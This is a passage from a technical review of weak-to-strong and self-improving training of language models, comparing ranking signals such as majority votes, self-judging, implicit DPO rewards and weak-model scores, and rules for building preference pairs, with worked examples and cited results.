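Training on these judgements achieved little. Zhou and colleagues compared the models' answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of everyday instructions, using a win rate that corrects for length. After three rounds, this win rate had risen from 10.65 to 10.74 per cent for the fine-tuned Mistral 7B and from 23.52 to 24.01 per cent for the instruction-tuned version. The instruction-tuned version's uncorrected win rate rose much more, from 16.14 to 28.44 per cent, but its answers had nearly doubled in length. In *CREAM*, Wang,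 He and colleagues (2024) likewise found that models of about 7 billion parameters got worse after one round of training on their own prompted judgements.

A strong student is likely to be larger than this, and Yuan and colleagues did see improvement with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. Self-judging calls for more caution in maths, because earlier work found that language models struggle to tell whether their own solutions to difficult problems are correct. Prasad and colleagues chose votes instead for this reason.

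### The implicit reward

The implicit reward works for any text for which the student's and reference model's probabilities are available, and it requires no judging prompt or final answer. It usually gives fewer ties than a five-point grade. The factor β changes the size of the scores but not their order.

The difficulty is what the score measures in the first round, when the reference has to be a different model, such as the pretrained one. One can derive what happens then. Let $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ be the pretrained model's probability of an answer, and $w(y \mid x)$ the weak supervisor's. The SFT loss is lowest, on average, when the student reproduces $w$ exactly. Real training stops short of that, so suppose the student ends up a fraction $\lambda$ of the way there, measured in log-probabilities:

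$$\log \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x) = (1-\lambda)\log \pi_0(y \mid x) + \lambda \log w(y \mid x) - \log C(x)$$

The term $C(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. Subtracting $\log \pi_0$ and multiplying by $\beta$ gives the implicit reward:

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta\lambda \log \frac{w(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} - \beta \log C(x)$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a question, so the ranking depends only on how much likelier the weak supervisor is to give an answer than the pretrained model was. A mistake that is typical of the supervisor but rare in the pretrained model gets a high reward.

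The table shows what this can do in the earlier example of the supervisor that overlooks "twice", with each final answer treated as a single outcome. The values in the first two rows are invented, and the others are calculated from the formulas with $\lambda = 0.5$. The remaining probability goes to other answers.

| | Right answer | Answer that ignores "twice" |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model's probability | 0.50 | 0.20 |
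| Weak supervisor's probability | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Student's probability after SFT | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| Log ratio of student to pretrained model | −0.16 | +0.65 |

The student still gives the right answer more often than the wrong one, so with enough samples a majority vote would probably label the pair correctly. But the implicit reward ranks the wrong answer higher, so training on its label with DPO would push the student towards an error it had only partly learned.

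The same property can also help. If weak labels raise a right answer from 5 to 20 per cent while a common wrong answer falls from 60 to 50, the implicit reward favours the right answer, while a majority vote still picks the wrong one. Which case is more common depends on what the student learned from the weak labels. The derivation also assumes that the student moves towards the supervisor separately on each question, but in real fine-tuning, what it learns from one question affects its answers to others. Training on clear, mostly correct weak solutions might make the student more careful even on questions the supervisor gets wrong.

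*CREAM* contains the experiment closest to this derivation. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned two models, a Llama 3 and a Llama 2 of about 7 billion parameters each, on roughly 3,400 examples. They then drew five answers per question and ranked them by the log ratio between the fine-tuned model and the original one, as above. But humans wrote the examples, so the reward could not favour a weak supervisor's mistakes.

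The rankings of the student's own answers were unreliable, with pairwise accuracy never exceeding 70 per cent. One round of ordinary DPO on these rankings raised Llama 3's average over five question-answering benchmarks from 80.24 to 80.99 per cent, but lowered Llama 2's from 49.35 to 48.00. When an external reward model ranked the answers, with help from the benchmarks' own labels, Llama 2 reached 58.86 per cent. Llama 2 could therefore have learned a good deal from its own answers, and poor ranking is the most likely reason it didn't.

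One could test the derivation directly by repeating this experiment with weak labels and counting how often the implicit reward ranks the supervisor's own mistake above a correct sample. This would require true answers for the count, but no further training.

### Implicit rewards on unfamiliar text

After a round of DPO, the implicit reward also reflects the preference pairs the student has just trained on. It might then work as a general judge of quality, as a separately trained reward model is supposed to. Such a model, often called an explicit reward model, adds a small layer to a language model to turn its internal representation of an answer into a score.

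Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained explicit and implicit reward models on the same preference data, using Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. On held-out examples from the training dataset, the two did about equally well, with the explicit model ahead in 52 per cent of experiments. On other datasets, the explicit model was ahead in more than 90 per cent of experiments. Across five such shifts in the data, the implicit model's accuracy fell by 3 per cent on average and by at most 7 per cent.

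Those losses are modest, but they recur under the conditions an iterative loop creates. Lin and colleagues tested new prompts and new kinds of answer separately, and the implicit reward did worse in both cases. In a loop, the answers change whenever the student does, and the prompts may change too. Lin and colleagues also ran two further rounds of DPO on an instruction-tuned Gemma 2B. The length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval rose from 10.09 to 13.86 per cent with the explicit model as ranker, but only to 11.13 per cent with the implicit reward.

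Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, looked for the cause. The two kinds of reward model can share the same data, loss and language model, and differ only in how they compute the score. Their theory and experiments indicate that the implicit reward relies more heavily on superficial cues in individual tokens. This is plausible because the score is a sum over the exact tokens of an answer, so a paraphrase can change the score without changing the meaning. A weak supervisor's stock phrases could easily become such cues, and an answer might score well because it sounds like the supervisor.

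But replacing the implicit reward with an explicit one doesn't solve the problem of weak supervision. Lin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model on existing preference data. In the loop described here, an explicit reward model would have to learn from weak or self-made labels and could learn their mistakes too.

### When the judge and the implicit reward disagree

A student trained with DPO can score an answer in at least two ways, by prompted judgement and by its implicit reward. Zhou and colleagues checked whether the two agree by comparing them on the same pairs in each of three rounds, in which Mistral 7B judged its own answers and trained on the resulting pairs.

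| Round | Disagreement on pairs from the previous round | Disagreement on new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.00% | 49.53% |
| 2 | 48.61% | 50.33% |
| 3 | 48.29% | 52.47% |

The two rankers disagreed on about half the pairs, as often as if each had tossed a coin. On pairs the model has already trained on, the implicit reward usually stays close to the old labels, which came from an earlier version of the judge. Zhou and colleagues therefore think disagreement on those pairs mainly shows how much the judge's decisions have changed. That could mean the judge has improved, or that it was never reliable.

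Disagreement between the two signals is useful for filtering. When both favoured the same answer, they were more accurate on RewardBench than either was alone. Zhou and colleagues' training method keeps a pair for DPO only if the signals agree, and adds a loss that trains them to agree with high confidence. With the fine-tuned Mistral 7B, three rounds raised the length-corrected win rate from 10.81 to 24.92 per cent, compared with 14.15 per cent when ranking by the implicit reward alone and 15.91 per cent when ranking by an external reward model.

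That is a large improvement on general instructions, but the model's GSM8K score hardly changed (36.62 per cent before, 36.47 after). The training prompts contained little mathematics, so this result reflects the data more than the method. A more serious limitation under weak supervision is that both signals come from the same weights, so an inherited error may pass the filter. The added loss could make this more common, because the two signals can agree when both are wrong.

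### Plain log-probability

The simplest score is the log-probability of the answer under the student alone. It needs no reference model, judging prompt or parsing of final answers. Ranking by this score favors the answers the student was most likely to write, so it is more closely tied to the student's existing behavior than any other signal here.

In the example with "twice", the student still gave the right answer a higher probability because its probabilities partly reflect those of the pretrained model. The implicit reward subtracts the pretrained model's log-probability, so it measures only the change from fine-tuning. Ranking by log-probability is therefore less sensitive to a partly learned error, but it gives full weight to the pretrained model's errors.

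Log-probability takes less compute than a majority vote, but the two can rank answers differently. A vote adds up all the solutions that reach the same final answer, while log-probability scores one particular text. Suppose a student can reach the right answer through eight solutions, each with a probability of 5 per cent, and a wrong answer through a single solution with a probability of 20 per cent. The right answer would get 40 per cent of the vote on average and the wrong answer 20 per cent, yet the wrong solution has the highest log-probability. Log-probability therefore suits tasks with one standard wording but does badly when good answers vary.

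Ranking answers by their total probability also usually favors shorter ones, because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one. If one solution has 50 tokens and another has 100, and both average a log-probability of −0.5 per token, their totals are −25 and −50. Dividing by length removes this difference, but it can favor padded answers, because predictable filler raises the average.

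There is little experimental evidence for using log-probability as the main ranker. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* bases its theory on log-probability as the reward, but a theory of how such training converges can't establish that the most likely answer is correct. Wang and colleagues rank by log-probability only in the first round. Their method compares each round's ranking with the previous one, but in the first round the earlier model is also the reference, so its implicit rewards would all be zero and they use its log-probability instead.

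### Scores from weak models

Weak models can also rank the student's answers, even when they couldn't have written them. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* does this with up to five weak models. The student writes several answers, and each weak model computes the probability it would assign to each of them, token by token, without generating anything. The score is a weighted sum,

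$$s(y) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \omega_i\, P(y \mid x, \theta_i)$$

where $\theta_i$ stands for the $i$-th weak model and $\omega_i$ for its preset weight. The answer with the highest score becomes the chosen one, and the answer with the lowest becomes the rejected one. As written, the formula adds probabilities rather than their logarithms, so one weak model that finds an answer very likely can outweigh the others.

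The method uses several weak models because they make different mistakes. On SciQ, a set of science exam questions turned into a right-or-wrong classification task, the five models agreed only about 75 per cent of the time. The Bayesian part of the method uses this disagreement during SFT. For each class $k$, the student predicts a positive number $\alpha_k$ that works like a count of evidence. A weak label for that class adds a loss of $\log \alpha_0 - \log \alpha_k$, where $\alpha_0$ is the total over all classes, and a penalty discourages evidence for the wrong classes. When the weak models disagree, the student learns to spread its evidence across classes instead of copying one of them.

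With Qwen 7B as the student, this gave a PGR of 0.83 on SciQ, compared with 0.75 for simply combining the five models' losses and 0.71 for the best single supervisor. These figures cover only the first stage, because there were no sampled answers to rank.

The experiment tested the ranking on slot filling, in which a model extracts details such as a restaurant's name from a request to a home assistant. The student was Llama 2 7B, and the metric was SLU-F1, which gives partial credit for near matches. The weak models scored between 0.651 and 0.680, and the ceiling was 0.748. After SFT with the Bayesian method, the student scored 0.721 on average, a PGR of 0.668. It then trained on pairs ranked by the weak models, using conservative DPO, which allows for some wrong labels. This raised the score to 0.724 and the PGR to 0.705.

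All three runs improved, which is encouraging, but the average gain was only 0.003, much smaller than the differences between runs. Nearly all the progress came from SFT. The experiment also didn't compare the weak models' ranking with a majority vote or any other signal, so it can't show that weak models were the best choice of ranker.

Another result in the same paper is less favourable to the scoring rule. In joint decoding, the weak models write candidate answers and score them with the same weighted sum, and only the highest-scoring answer becomes a training label for the student. This gave a PGR of about 0.44 with three weak models but less than 0.1 with five. According to the paper, the cause may be TinyLlama, one of the two added models. TinyLlama was among the most accurate of the five, but a student that learned from it alone did no better than TinyLlama. A weak model's accuracy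 is evidently a poor guide to how useful its scores will be.

Ranking answers by a weak model's probabilities works better for short, structured outputs, because the probability it assigns to a restaurant's name mostly reflects whether the name is right. For a long proof, the probability would also depend heavily on style and on whether the weak model could follow the argument. All the weak models may assign a low probability to a correct solution that is beyond their ability, and ranking by their scores would then push the student back towards answers the weak models could have written. Adding more weak models helps only if they make different errors.

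### The signals side by side

| Signal | Tasks it suits | Source of information | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority answer | Maths, logic and other tasks with a final answer that a program can compare | Agreement among the student's samples | A mistake the student makes repeatedly wins the vote |
| Student as judge | Open-ended instructions, with a student that can already judge | The student's response to a grading prompt | Near-random verdicts from small models, and a bias towards length |
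| Implicit reward | Text similar to what the student trained on | The change in probability since the reference model | A high score for whatever training made likelier, including the supervisor's mistakes |
| Plain log-probability | Short answers with one standard wording | The student's own probabilities | A common phrasing beats a correct answer that has many phrasings |
| Weak models' scores | Short, structured outputs, with several supervisors that make different mistakes | The weak models' probabilities for the student's text | A low score for correct answers that the weak models can't follow |

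## Choosing who writes the preferred and the rejected answer

A majority vote determines which final answer is treated as correct, but DPO trains on whole solutions. These can come from the ten solutions the student wrote for the vote or from the weak supervisor's solution to the same question in the first stage. The choice affects the result even when the vote stays the same.

### How the pairs come about

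Yang and colleagues illustrate their rule with a question about roommates. Bob has ten, and John has five more than twice as many as Bob. The supervisor overlooks "twice", adds 10 and 5, and answers 15. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. The student, which has trained on both weak-written and student-written solutions, draws ten samples at temperature 1.0. Some work out 2 × 10 + 5 directly and others set up an equation, but they arrive at 25.
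2. The answer 25 has passed the threshold of six votes, so it counts as correct.
3. The supervisor's answer, 15, differs from the majority answer, so its solution becomes the rejected one. A randomly picked student solution ending in 25 becomes the chosen one.
4. Had the supervisor also answered 25, its solution would have become the chosen one, and a student sample with a different final answer would have been the rejected one.

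The supervisor contributes text to every pair but does not affect which final answer counts as right. The rule also brings back weak solutions that the agreement filter removed in the first stage. They were poor examples to imitate, but wrong solutions are useful as rejected answers.

In the roommate example, the student could already solve the problem, so training on this pair is useful only if it also helps with questions where the student still makes the same mistake. Yang and colleagues say the student learns to avoid the supervisor's error, but they don't count how often the student overlooked such words before and after training.

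### School maths and competition maths

The table gives the accuracy of Llama 2 70B before and after preference training, in per cent.

| Task and supervisor | After the first stage | After DPO | After ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Gemma 2B | 56.03 | 64.52 | 63.91 |
| GSM8K, Llama 2 7B | 62.62 | 66.19 | 68.16 |
| GSM8K, Mistral 7B | 68.39 | 70.96 | 72.18 |
| MATH, Gemma 2B | 14.20 | 11.60 | 16.00 |
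| MATH, Llama 2 7B | 14.00 | 12.00 | 15.00 |
| MATH, Mistral 7B | 14.80 | 13.40 | 17.00 |

On GSM8K, DPO added between 2.57 and 8.49 points. The largest gain, with Gemma 2B as supervisor, slightly overstates the benefit because the student that entered the second stage scored 4 points below the one trained only on its own solutions. Compared with the best first-stage student for each supervisor, DPO gained 4.40 points with Gemma, 2.43 with Llama and 2.57 with Mistral. The test has 1,319 questions, which gives a single score a standard error of about 1.3 points. Any one of these gains could therefore be partly luck, but scores improved under all three supervisors with both losses.

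On MATH, only ORPO helped. The name stands for odds ratio preference optimization, a loss that Hong, Lee and Thorne introduced in 2024. It combines imitation of the chosen answer with a comparison of the two answers:

$$L_{\text{ORPO}} = L_{\text{SFT}}(y_w) - \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}(y_w)}{\text{odds}(y_l)}\right), \qquad \text{odds}(y) = \frac{p(y)}{1-p(y)}$$

Here $p(y)$ is the geometric mean of the student's token probabilities over the answer, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the comparison. If the student gives the chosen answer's tokens a typical probability of 0.8 and the rejected answer's 0.5, the odds are 4 and 1. The SFT term penalises the student for widening the gap by making both answers less probable, which DPO allows. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes DPO's losses on MATH to this lack of regularisation.

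The pairs were probably poor as well. For 60 to 66 per cent of the MATH test problems, none of ten samples from the first-stage student was correct. If the training problems were about as hard, the student had no correct solution to choose for most of them. The six-vote threshold removes many such problems, but not those on which the student keeps making the same mistake. ORPO may simply do less damage with such pairs.

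The MATH test has only 500 problems, so the individual changes are small. The model solves 7 to 13 fewer problems after DPO and 5 to 11 more after ORPO. Two of the paper's tables swap the Gemma and Mistral starting scores, which would shift these changes by three problems but not reverse any of them. The gap between the two loss functions is more convincing, with ORPO ahead by 15 to 22 problems under each supervisor. But Yang and colleagues tried three weights for ORPO and only one setting for DPO, and they list no separate validation set, so some of ORPO's advantage may come from tuning.

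They also report that on the two hardest levels of MATH, the ORPO student beat the strong ceiling. The ceiling student had learned from correct solutions through SFT alone, so the two students differed in training method as well as labels, which makes the result less surprising. A student given both correct solutions and preference training might have done better than either.

### A harder test with Llama 3

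Yang and colleagues first tried Llama 3 70B on the same two datasets. Prompting it with worked examples already brought out most of its ability, and further training helped little or even hurt. This seriously limits the Llama 2 results, because if a newer model needs only a good prompt, either stage has less to recover.

They therefore moved to OlympicArena, a collection of olympiad problems from several disciplines, with 6,020 training questions and 313 test questions. The supervisor, Llama 3 8B Instruct, scored 11.82 per cent. After the first stage (agreement filtering and SFT), the 70B student scored the same. Preference training then raised its score to 15.65 per cent, compared with 12.46 per cent for a student that imitated all the weak solutions. They don't say whether DPO or ORPO produced this result.

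The scores correspond to 37, 49 and 39 correct answers out of 313, so the advantage over full imitation is ten questions. If the two scores are treated as independent, the standard error of their difference is about 2.8 percentage points, and the difference is only 3.19. A paired comparison could be more favourable, because both students answered the same questions. It would reach the usual 5 per cent significance level if exactly one student was right on about 20 questions or fewer (for example, 15 for the better student and 5 for the other), but not if that number was 30. Yang and colleagues don't report that number. The result is encouraging, but too uncertain to rely on heavily.

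### Mixed pairs against self-written pairs

The most informative comparison uses Llama 2 7B as the supervisor on GSM8K. DPO gained 3.57 points when every pair contained the supervisor's text and lost 0.22 with self-written pairs, a difference of 50 test questions. If only one of the two students was right on 15 per cent of the questions, or about 200, chance would typically produce a net difference of around 14, so sampling error in the test is unlikely to explain the gap. Variation between training runs is harder to rule out, because there is only one run of each kind.

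Better judgement by the weak supervisor can't explain the difference between the two runs, because the student's vote set the labels in both, and the supervisor was right on only about a third of the test questions. The difference must come from the text of the pairs or from which questions produced them.

Yang and colleagues' explanation is that the student's frequent answers are ranked above its rare ones. This ranking could well add little, because they test the student with greedy decoding, in which it always takes the most probable next token. If the student answers 25 in nine of ten samples and slips once, greedy decoding will usually produce 25 anyway. Training the student to avoid the slip then makes its samples more uniform without changing its test score.

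This explanation is incomplete, though. Mixed pairs also rank the student's majority answer above another answer, and they helped. Prasad and colleagues also got large gains from self-written pairs, though they started from a less trained model. Some property of the supervisor's text must matter too, and it could be any of several.

A weak solution may be a more useful negative example than one of the student's own minority answers. The student has just trained on the supervisor's text and may have picked up some of the supervisor's habits, so rejecting solutions that show those habits could weaken them. A student's minority answer is more likely to be a random slip. The contrast between a weak solution and a student solution is probably also clearer, but it includes differences in wording. The student can therefore lower its loss by learning to recognise which model wrote a solution instead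 of recognising the error.

The shift in wording could explain part of the gain from DPO. Gemma 2B is usually wrong, so its text was probably rejected in most pairs, and DPO would have moved the student away from Gemma's way of writing and towards its own. That could raise the score, because under Gemma the student trained only on its own solutions was more accurate than the one trained on both kinds. This difference was largest with Gemma, and so was the gain from DPO. The gain was smallest with Mistral, where the student trained on both kinds was already the better one. The shift in wording can't explain all of the gain, because DPO took all three students 2.4 to 4.4 points past the ones trained only on their own solutions.

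The supervisor's text also produces pairs that the student can't make alone. If all ten of the student's samples agree, none of them can be the rejected answer, but a wrong solution from the supervisor can. Such agreement is common on easy questions. A student with a 95 per cent chance of answering correctly each time will be right in all ten samples about 60 per cent of the time. The mixed rule therefore covers every question the self-written rule covers, plus those where the student is unanimous and the supervisor disagrees. If the student were unanimous on 2,000 of the 7,000 training questions and the supervisor got half of those wrong, the mixed rule would add 1,000 pairs. These would be among the most reliable pairs, because unanimous answers are the most likely to be correct.

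Finally, the weak supervisor's answers may be safer to reject than the student's own. Suppose the student answers a question ten times, giving one wrong answer seven times, the right answer twice and another wrong answer once. The majority answer is wrong, and a self-written pair draws its rejected answer from the other three samples. Two of those are correct, so DPO has a two-in-three chance of training the student against a correct solution. If the supervisor disagrees with the majority on a question this hard, its answer is probably wrong too. Rejecting that answer ranks one wrong answer above another, which is wasteful but less harmful.

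A few more runs could separate these explanations. Limiting both kinds of data to the same questions would show how much the unanimous ones contribute. Having a student rewrite the weak solutions in its own words, while keeping their mistakes, would remove the difference in style. Checking the pairs against GSM8K's true answers would show how many of each kind had a wrong chosen answer and a correct rejected one. Yang and colleagues report the self-written run for only one supervisor, one dataset and one loss, so the evidence that mixed pairs are better is so far a single clear result.

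### The fine-tuned model over the pretrained one

A rejected answer can also come from an earlier version of the student. In *Optimizing Language Model's Reasoning Abilities with Weak Supervision*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2024) paired answers from a fine-tuned Llama 2 13B with answers from the same model before fine-tuning. They assumed that fine-tuning had improved the model, so they treated the fine-tuned model's answer as the preferred one without a vote. In the next round, the preferred answers came from the newly trained model and the rejected answers from the previous one.

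The experiments used PuzzleBen, a collection of riddles, puzzles and reasoning questions created for the paper. "Weak supervision" here means training on a small amount of good data, in this case 6,400 questions with human explanations that annotators had checked. Each round of DPO then used 6,400 new questions without answers.

| Stage | Accuracy, all pairs | Accuracy, filtered pairs |
|---|---|---|
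| Pretrained model | 10.38 | – |
| After SFT | 17.33 | – |
| After one round of DPO | 18.32 | 28.11 |
| After two rounds of DPO | 18.28 | 37.82 |

Tong and colleagues used the fine-tuned model itself as the filter. It compared the two answers to each question for relevance, coherence and detail, and they kept a pair only if the model chose its own answer. Accuracy more than doubled with this filter. Without it, labelling answers as preferred or rejected by which version wrote them raised accuracy by one point in the first round and not at all in the second.

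This effect is surprisingly large for a judge that answered only 17 per cent of the test questions correctly. It is harder to interpret because Tong and colleagues do not report how many pairs survived or how often the chosen answer was correct. The test questions are multiple choice, and if they usually have four options, guessing would score about 25 per cent. Both the pretrained and the fine-tuned model would then be below chance, and part of the improvement might come from learning to pick an option in the expected form. The loss printed in the paper adds to the uncertainty because it differs from standard DPO and, taken literally, would narrow the gap between the better and the worse answer.

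These pairs assume that the fine-tuned model writes better answers than the pretrained one, which is a less safe assumption when the labels are weak. In the first-stage results on GSM8K, Llama 2 70B trained on all of Gemma 2B's solutions beat the pretrained model prompted without examples, but did much worse than the pretrained model prompted with four worked solutions. If the rejected answers came from that four-example prompt, a rule that prefers the fine-tuned model would usually favor the worse writer. Using these pairs therefore requires some evidence that SFT on weak labels has improved on the best answers the pretrained model can give.

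### When the weak model writes the chosen answer

Like *MACPO*, *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* takes its chosen answers from weak models, but it first tries to get better text out of them. It uses two versions of one small model, before and after preference training, and generates each answer by contrastive decoding. At every step, a candidate token $y_t$ gets the score

$$g(y_t) = (1-\alpha)\log\frac{\pi_{\text{after}}(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{before}}(y_t)} + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{after}}(y_t)$$

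where both probabilities depend on the question and the tokens so far. The first term favours tokens that preference training made more likely, and the second favours tokens that are likely anyway. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.4 in both versions, while another rose from 0.1 to 0.3. With $\alpha = 0.5$, their scores are −0.46 and −0.05, so the second token wins even though it is still the less probable one. A cut-off removes tokens with less than a tenth of the top token's probability, because a rare token can have a high ratio and still make no sense.

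Summed over a whole answer, the first term is proportional to the small model's implicit reward. Contrastive decoding therefore searches for the answers that the small model's preference training favoured most. The student first learns to imitate these answers through SFT, then writes its own answer to each prompt, and DPO trains it to prefer the contrastive answer to its own.

The argument for this order is that the student imitates its teacher imperfectly, so its answers should have a lower implicit reward on average. Imperfect imitation often lowers the reward, but it doesn't have to. A higher reward under the small model's measure also doesn't mean that an answer is better, particularly if the student knows more than the small model.

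The results on general instructions are strong. The table shows the average over AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, a set of more difficult prompts, when 3-billion-parameter models write the chosen answers.

| Student | Before training | After SFT on contrastive answers | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 35.2 | 48.0 | 52.7 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 26.5 | 36.7 | 41.6 |

DPO added nearly 5 points in both cases, but SFT had already contributed more than two-thirds of the total gain. The methods ranked in the same order when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4 as the judge and when people rated a tenth of the answers. Some of the improvement reflects longer answers, since Qwen's raw win rate on AlpacaEval rose by 21.7 points but by only 10.7 after correction for length.

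This is a weak test of learning from a less capable teacher, for two reasons. First, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen teacher averaged 37.8 on these benchmarks after ordinary DPO, while the 7-billion-parameter student averaged 35.2 before this training. Second, the teacher's own preference training used the reward model ArmoRM to rank its answers, so the student could have gained from ArmoRM's judgements through the teacher's text.

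The gain didn't extend to mathematics. On GSM8K, Qwen went from 80.44 to 80.21 per cent and Llama from 75.28 to 75.66. The training prompts were general instructions, so this may only show that the method didn't harm performance on other kinds of prompts. Still, these experiments give no reason to use a weak model's solution as the preferred answer to a maths problem that the student can already solve more reliably.

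### Two weaker writers

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that the chosen answer doesn't need to be as good as the student's own. They propose that the student can learn from the difference in quality between the chosen and rejected answers, which they call the delta.

Their simplest experiment replaces quality with the number of bold section headings in an answer. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct initially wrote 5.9 on average. Fine-tuning it on answers with three headings lowered this to 4.4, as expected from imitation. DPO with three-heading answers chosen over two-heading answers raised it to 81.1. The model had learned to write more headings, and went well past the number in any of its training data. Reversing the pairs lowered the average to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged at 6.1.

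This shows that a student learning from a contrast can go beyond its examples, which is what weak supervision needs. The danger is that the pairs set no limit on how far it goes. In this experiment, more headings counted as better by definition, although hardly any reader would want 81.

A second experiment is closer to the loop. Geng and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the smaller Llama 3.2 3B Instruct each give their most probable answer to 50,000 prompts. They always labeled the larger model's answer as chosen, without using a vote or a judge. DPO on these pairs raised the larger model's average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.3, with improvements on seven. Reversing the pairs lowered the average to 63.2, and SFT on the model's own answers lowered it to 62.7. The gain from DPO is small, but the contrast with the reversed pairs suggests that the order mattered. The result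 also shows that a student can gain from rejecting a weaker model's text even when the chosen text is what it would have written anyway.

In the largest experiments, Geng and colleagues trained the student, an open instruction-tuned model called Tülu-3-8B-SFT, on answers from two smaller models of the same family. The larger of the two always wrote the preferred answer.

| Preference pairs | GSM8K score of the chosen answers' writer | Student's GSM8K score | Student's average over 11 benchmarks |
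|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | – | 76.0 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 66.2 | 79.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 75.7 | 81.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 77.7 | 83.4 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's original pairs | Several models, many of them much stronger | 84.2 | 63.0 |

The original Tülu 3 pairs used answers from models with up to 72 billion parameters and cost about 10,000 dollars to grade with GPT-4o. Training on pairs from two small Qwen models worked as well on average. Labelling the larger model's answer as the preferred one was also fairly accurate, as GPT-4o agreed with 80.5 per cent of these labels. Relabelling the data with GPT-4o's preferences gave an average score of 62.9, slightly lower than the 63.4 from labelling by model size alone.

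However, some of these models were stronger than the student on particular tasks. Qwen 2.5 3B scored 63.1 per cent on MATH, double the student's 31.2, so the student's rise to 42.6 there isn't evidence of learning from a weaker model. GSM8K is the fairer test because Qwen 2.5 1.5B scored almost 10 points below the student on it, yet still helped the student gain nearly 4 points.

The size of the quality gap between the two writers also matters. Geng and colleagues built pairs from all 21 combinations of seven Qwen models and had GPT-4o grade the answers from 1 to 5. Students generally improved more as the gap grew to about half a point, after which the gains levelled off. Once the chosen answer was at least as good as the student's own, its quality made little further difference. Pairs from the 1.5-billion-parameter model helped less than their gap would predict, probably because that model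 was so far behind the student.

A gap between the chosen and rejected answers did not always help, and the student got worse when it was trained to prefer the 72-billion-parameter model's answers over those from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter models. Both answers became less probable, and Geng and colleagues suspect that the student was learning to avoid text much better than its own. In the weak-to-strong setting, the supervisor's rejected solution is rarely that good, but the same could happen on questions where the supervisor is right and the student's vote is wrong.

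### Whose errors does the student share?

Geng and colleagues also analyse a simplified case that helps explain when weak text belongs in the chosen place and when in the rejected one. Each model is a linear classifier, represented by a direction in a high-dimensional space, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between this direction and the true one. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of these angles for the student, the writer of the chosen labels and the writer of the rejected labels. A cosine of 1 means a perfect classifier. Scale every direction to length one and let $e_0$, $e_c$ and $e_r$ be the parts at right angles to the truth, which represent the models' errors. Training can then improve the student if

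$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\, e_c - e_r\rangle > 0$$

provided there are enough dimensions and training stops before the student fits the writers' errors. The first term is the useful signal, which is positive whenever the chosen writer is more accurate than the rejected one. The second depends on whose errors the student shares. If they resemble the chosen writer's errors, training makes them worse. If they resemble the rejected writer's errors, training reduces them.

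Geng and colleagues show that the second term is usually close to zero for two unrelated writers, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost at right angles. In weak-to-strong training, the student has learned from the supervisor's labels and shares some of its errors, so this result doesn't apply. The formula then implies that the supervisor's text is more useful as the rejected answer, and more harmful as the chosen answer, than text from an unrelated model of the same accuracy.

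One can also put the student itself in the chosen place, as in the experiment with the two Llama siblings. Then $\alpha_c = \alpha_0$ and $e_c = e_0$, and the condition simplifies to

$$\alpha_0\,\langle e_0, e_r\rangle > \alpha_r\,(1-\alpha_0^2)$$

If the rejected writer is better than chance and its errors are uncorrelated with the student's, the left side is zero and the condition fails, because moving the student away from such a writer mostly moves it away from correct answers. With a student that is 86 per cent accurate and a rejected writer that is 75 per cent accurate ($\alpha_0 = 0.9$, $\alpha_r = 0.7$), the correlation between their errors must exceed about 0.47 for the student to improve. Two models from the same family might well meet that condition, and so might a student and the supervisor it has just imitated.

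A linear classifier is much simpler than a 70-billion-parameter model writing maths solutions. In these pairs, the order also depends only on who wrote each answer, whereas Yang and colleagues used a vote to order the answers to each question. But the prediction is easy to test. One could keep the student's chosen solutions fixed and take the rejected ones either from the student's own supervisor or from an equally accurate model that played no part in the student's training. If weak text is useful because of shared errors, the supervisor's solutions should produce the better student.

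## When a round corrects weak errors and when it reinforces them

Mixed pairs include the supervisor's text. When the student writes both answers itself, it ranks them using only its own probabilities, so the effect of a round depends on how it distributes probability among the possible answers to each question. An invented example shows how one round can both raise accuracy and entrench errors.

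### One round on a hundred questions

Suppose a student has finished the first stage and is given 100 training questions. On 60, it gives the right answer with probability 0.7. On 25, it has learned the supervisor's wrong answer, which it gives with probability 0.7, and it gives the right one with probability 0.2. On the last 15, no answer has a probability above 0.35. The ranking signal is the majority answer with a threshold of 0.6, and the student samples often enough to measure its confidence exactly.

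| Questions | Most common answer | Passes the threshold? | Expected correct samples before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 the student mostly gets right | Right (0.7) | Yes | 42 | 60 |
| 25 with an inherited error | Wrong (0.7) | Yes | 5 | 0 |
| 15 with no clear favourite | Varies (at most 0.35) | No | – | – |

The threshold keeps 85 questions, and 60 of their labels (71 per cent) are right. The last column assumes that, after training, the model always gives the majority answer to each of these questions. With one sample per question, the expected number of correct answers then rises from 47 to 60. But the most likely answer is right on the same 60 questions before and after the round. On the other 25, the wrong answer goes from 70 per cent of samples to all of them.

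Before the round, the model gave the right answer to those 25 questions in one sample in five, and after it the model never does. Ten samples per question would have included at least one right answer on about 82 of the 85 questions before the round, but only on 60 afterwards.

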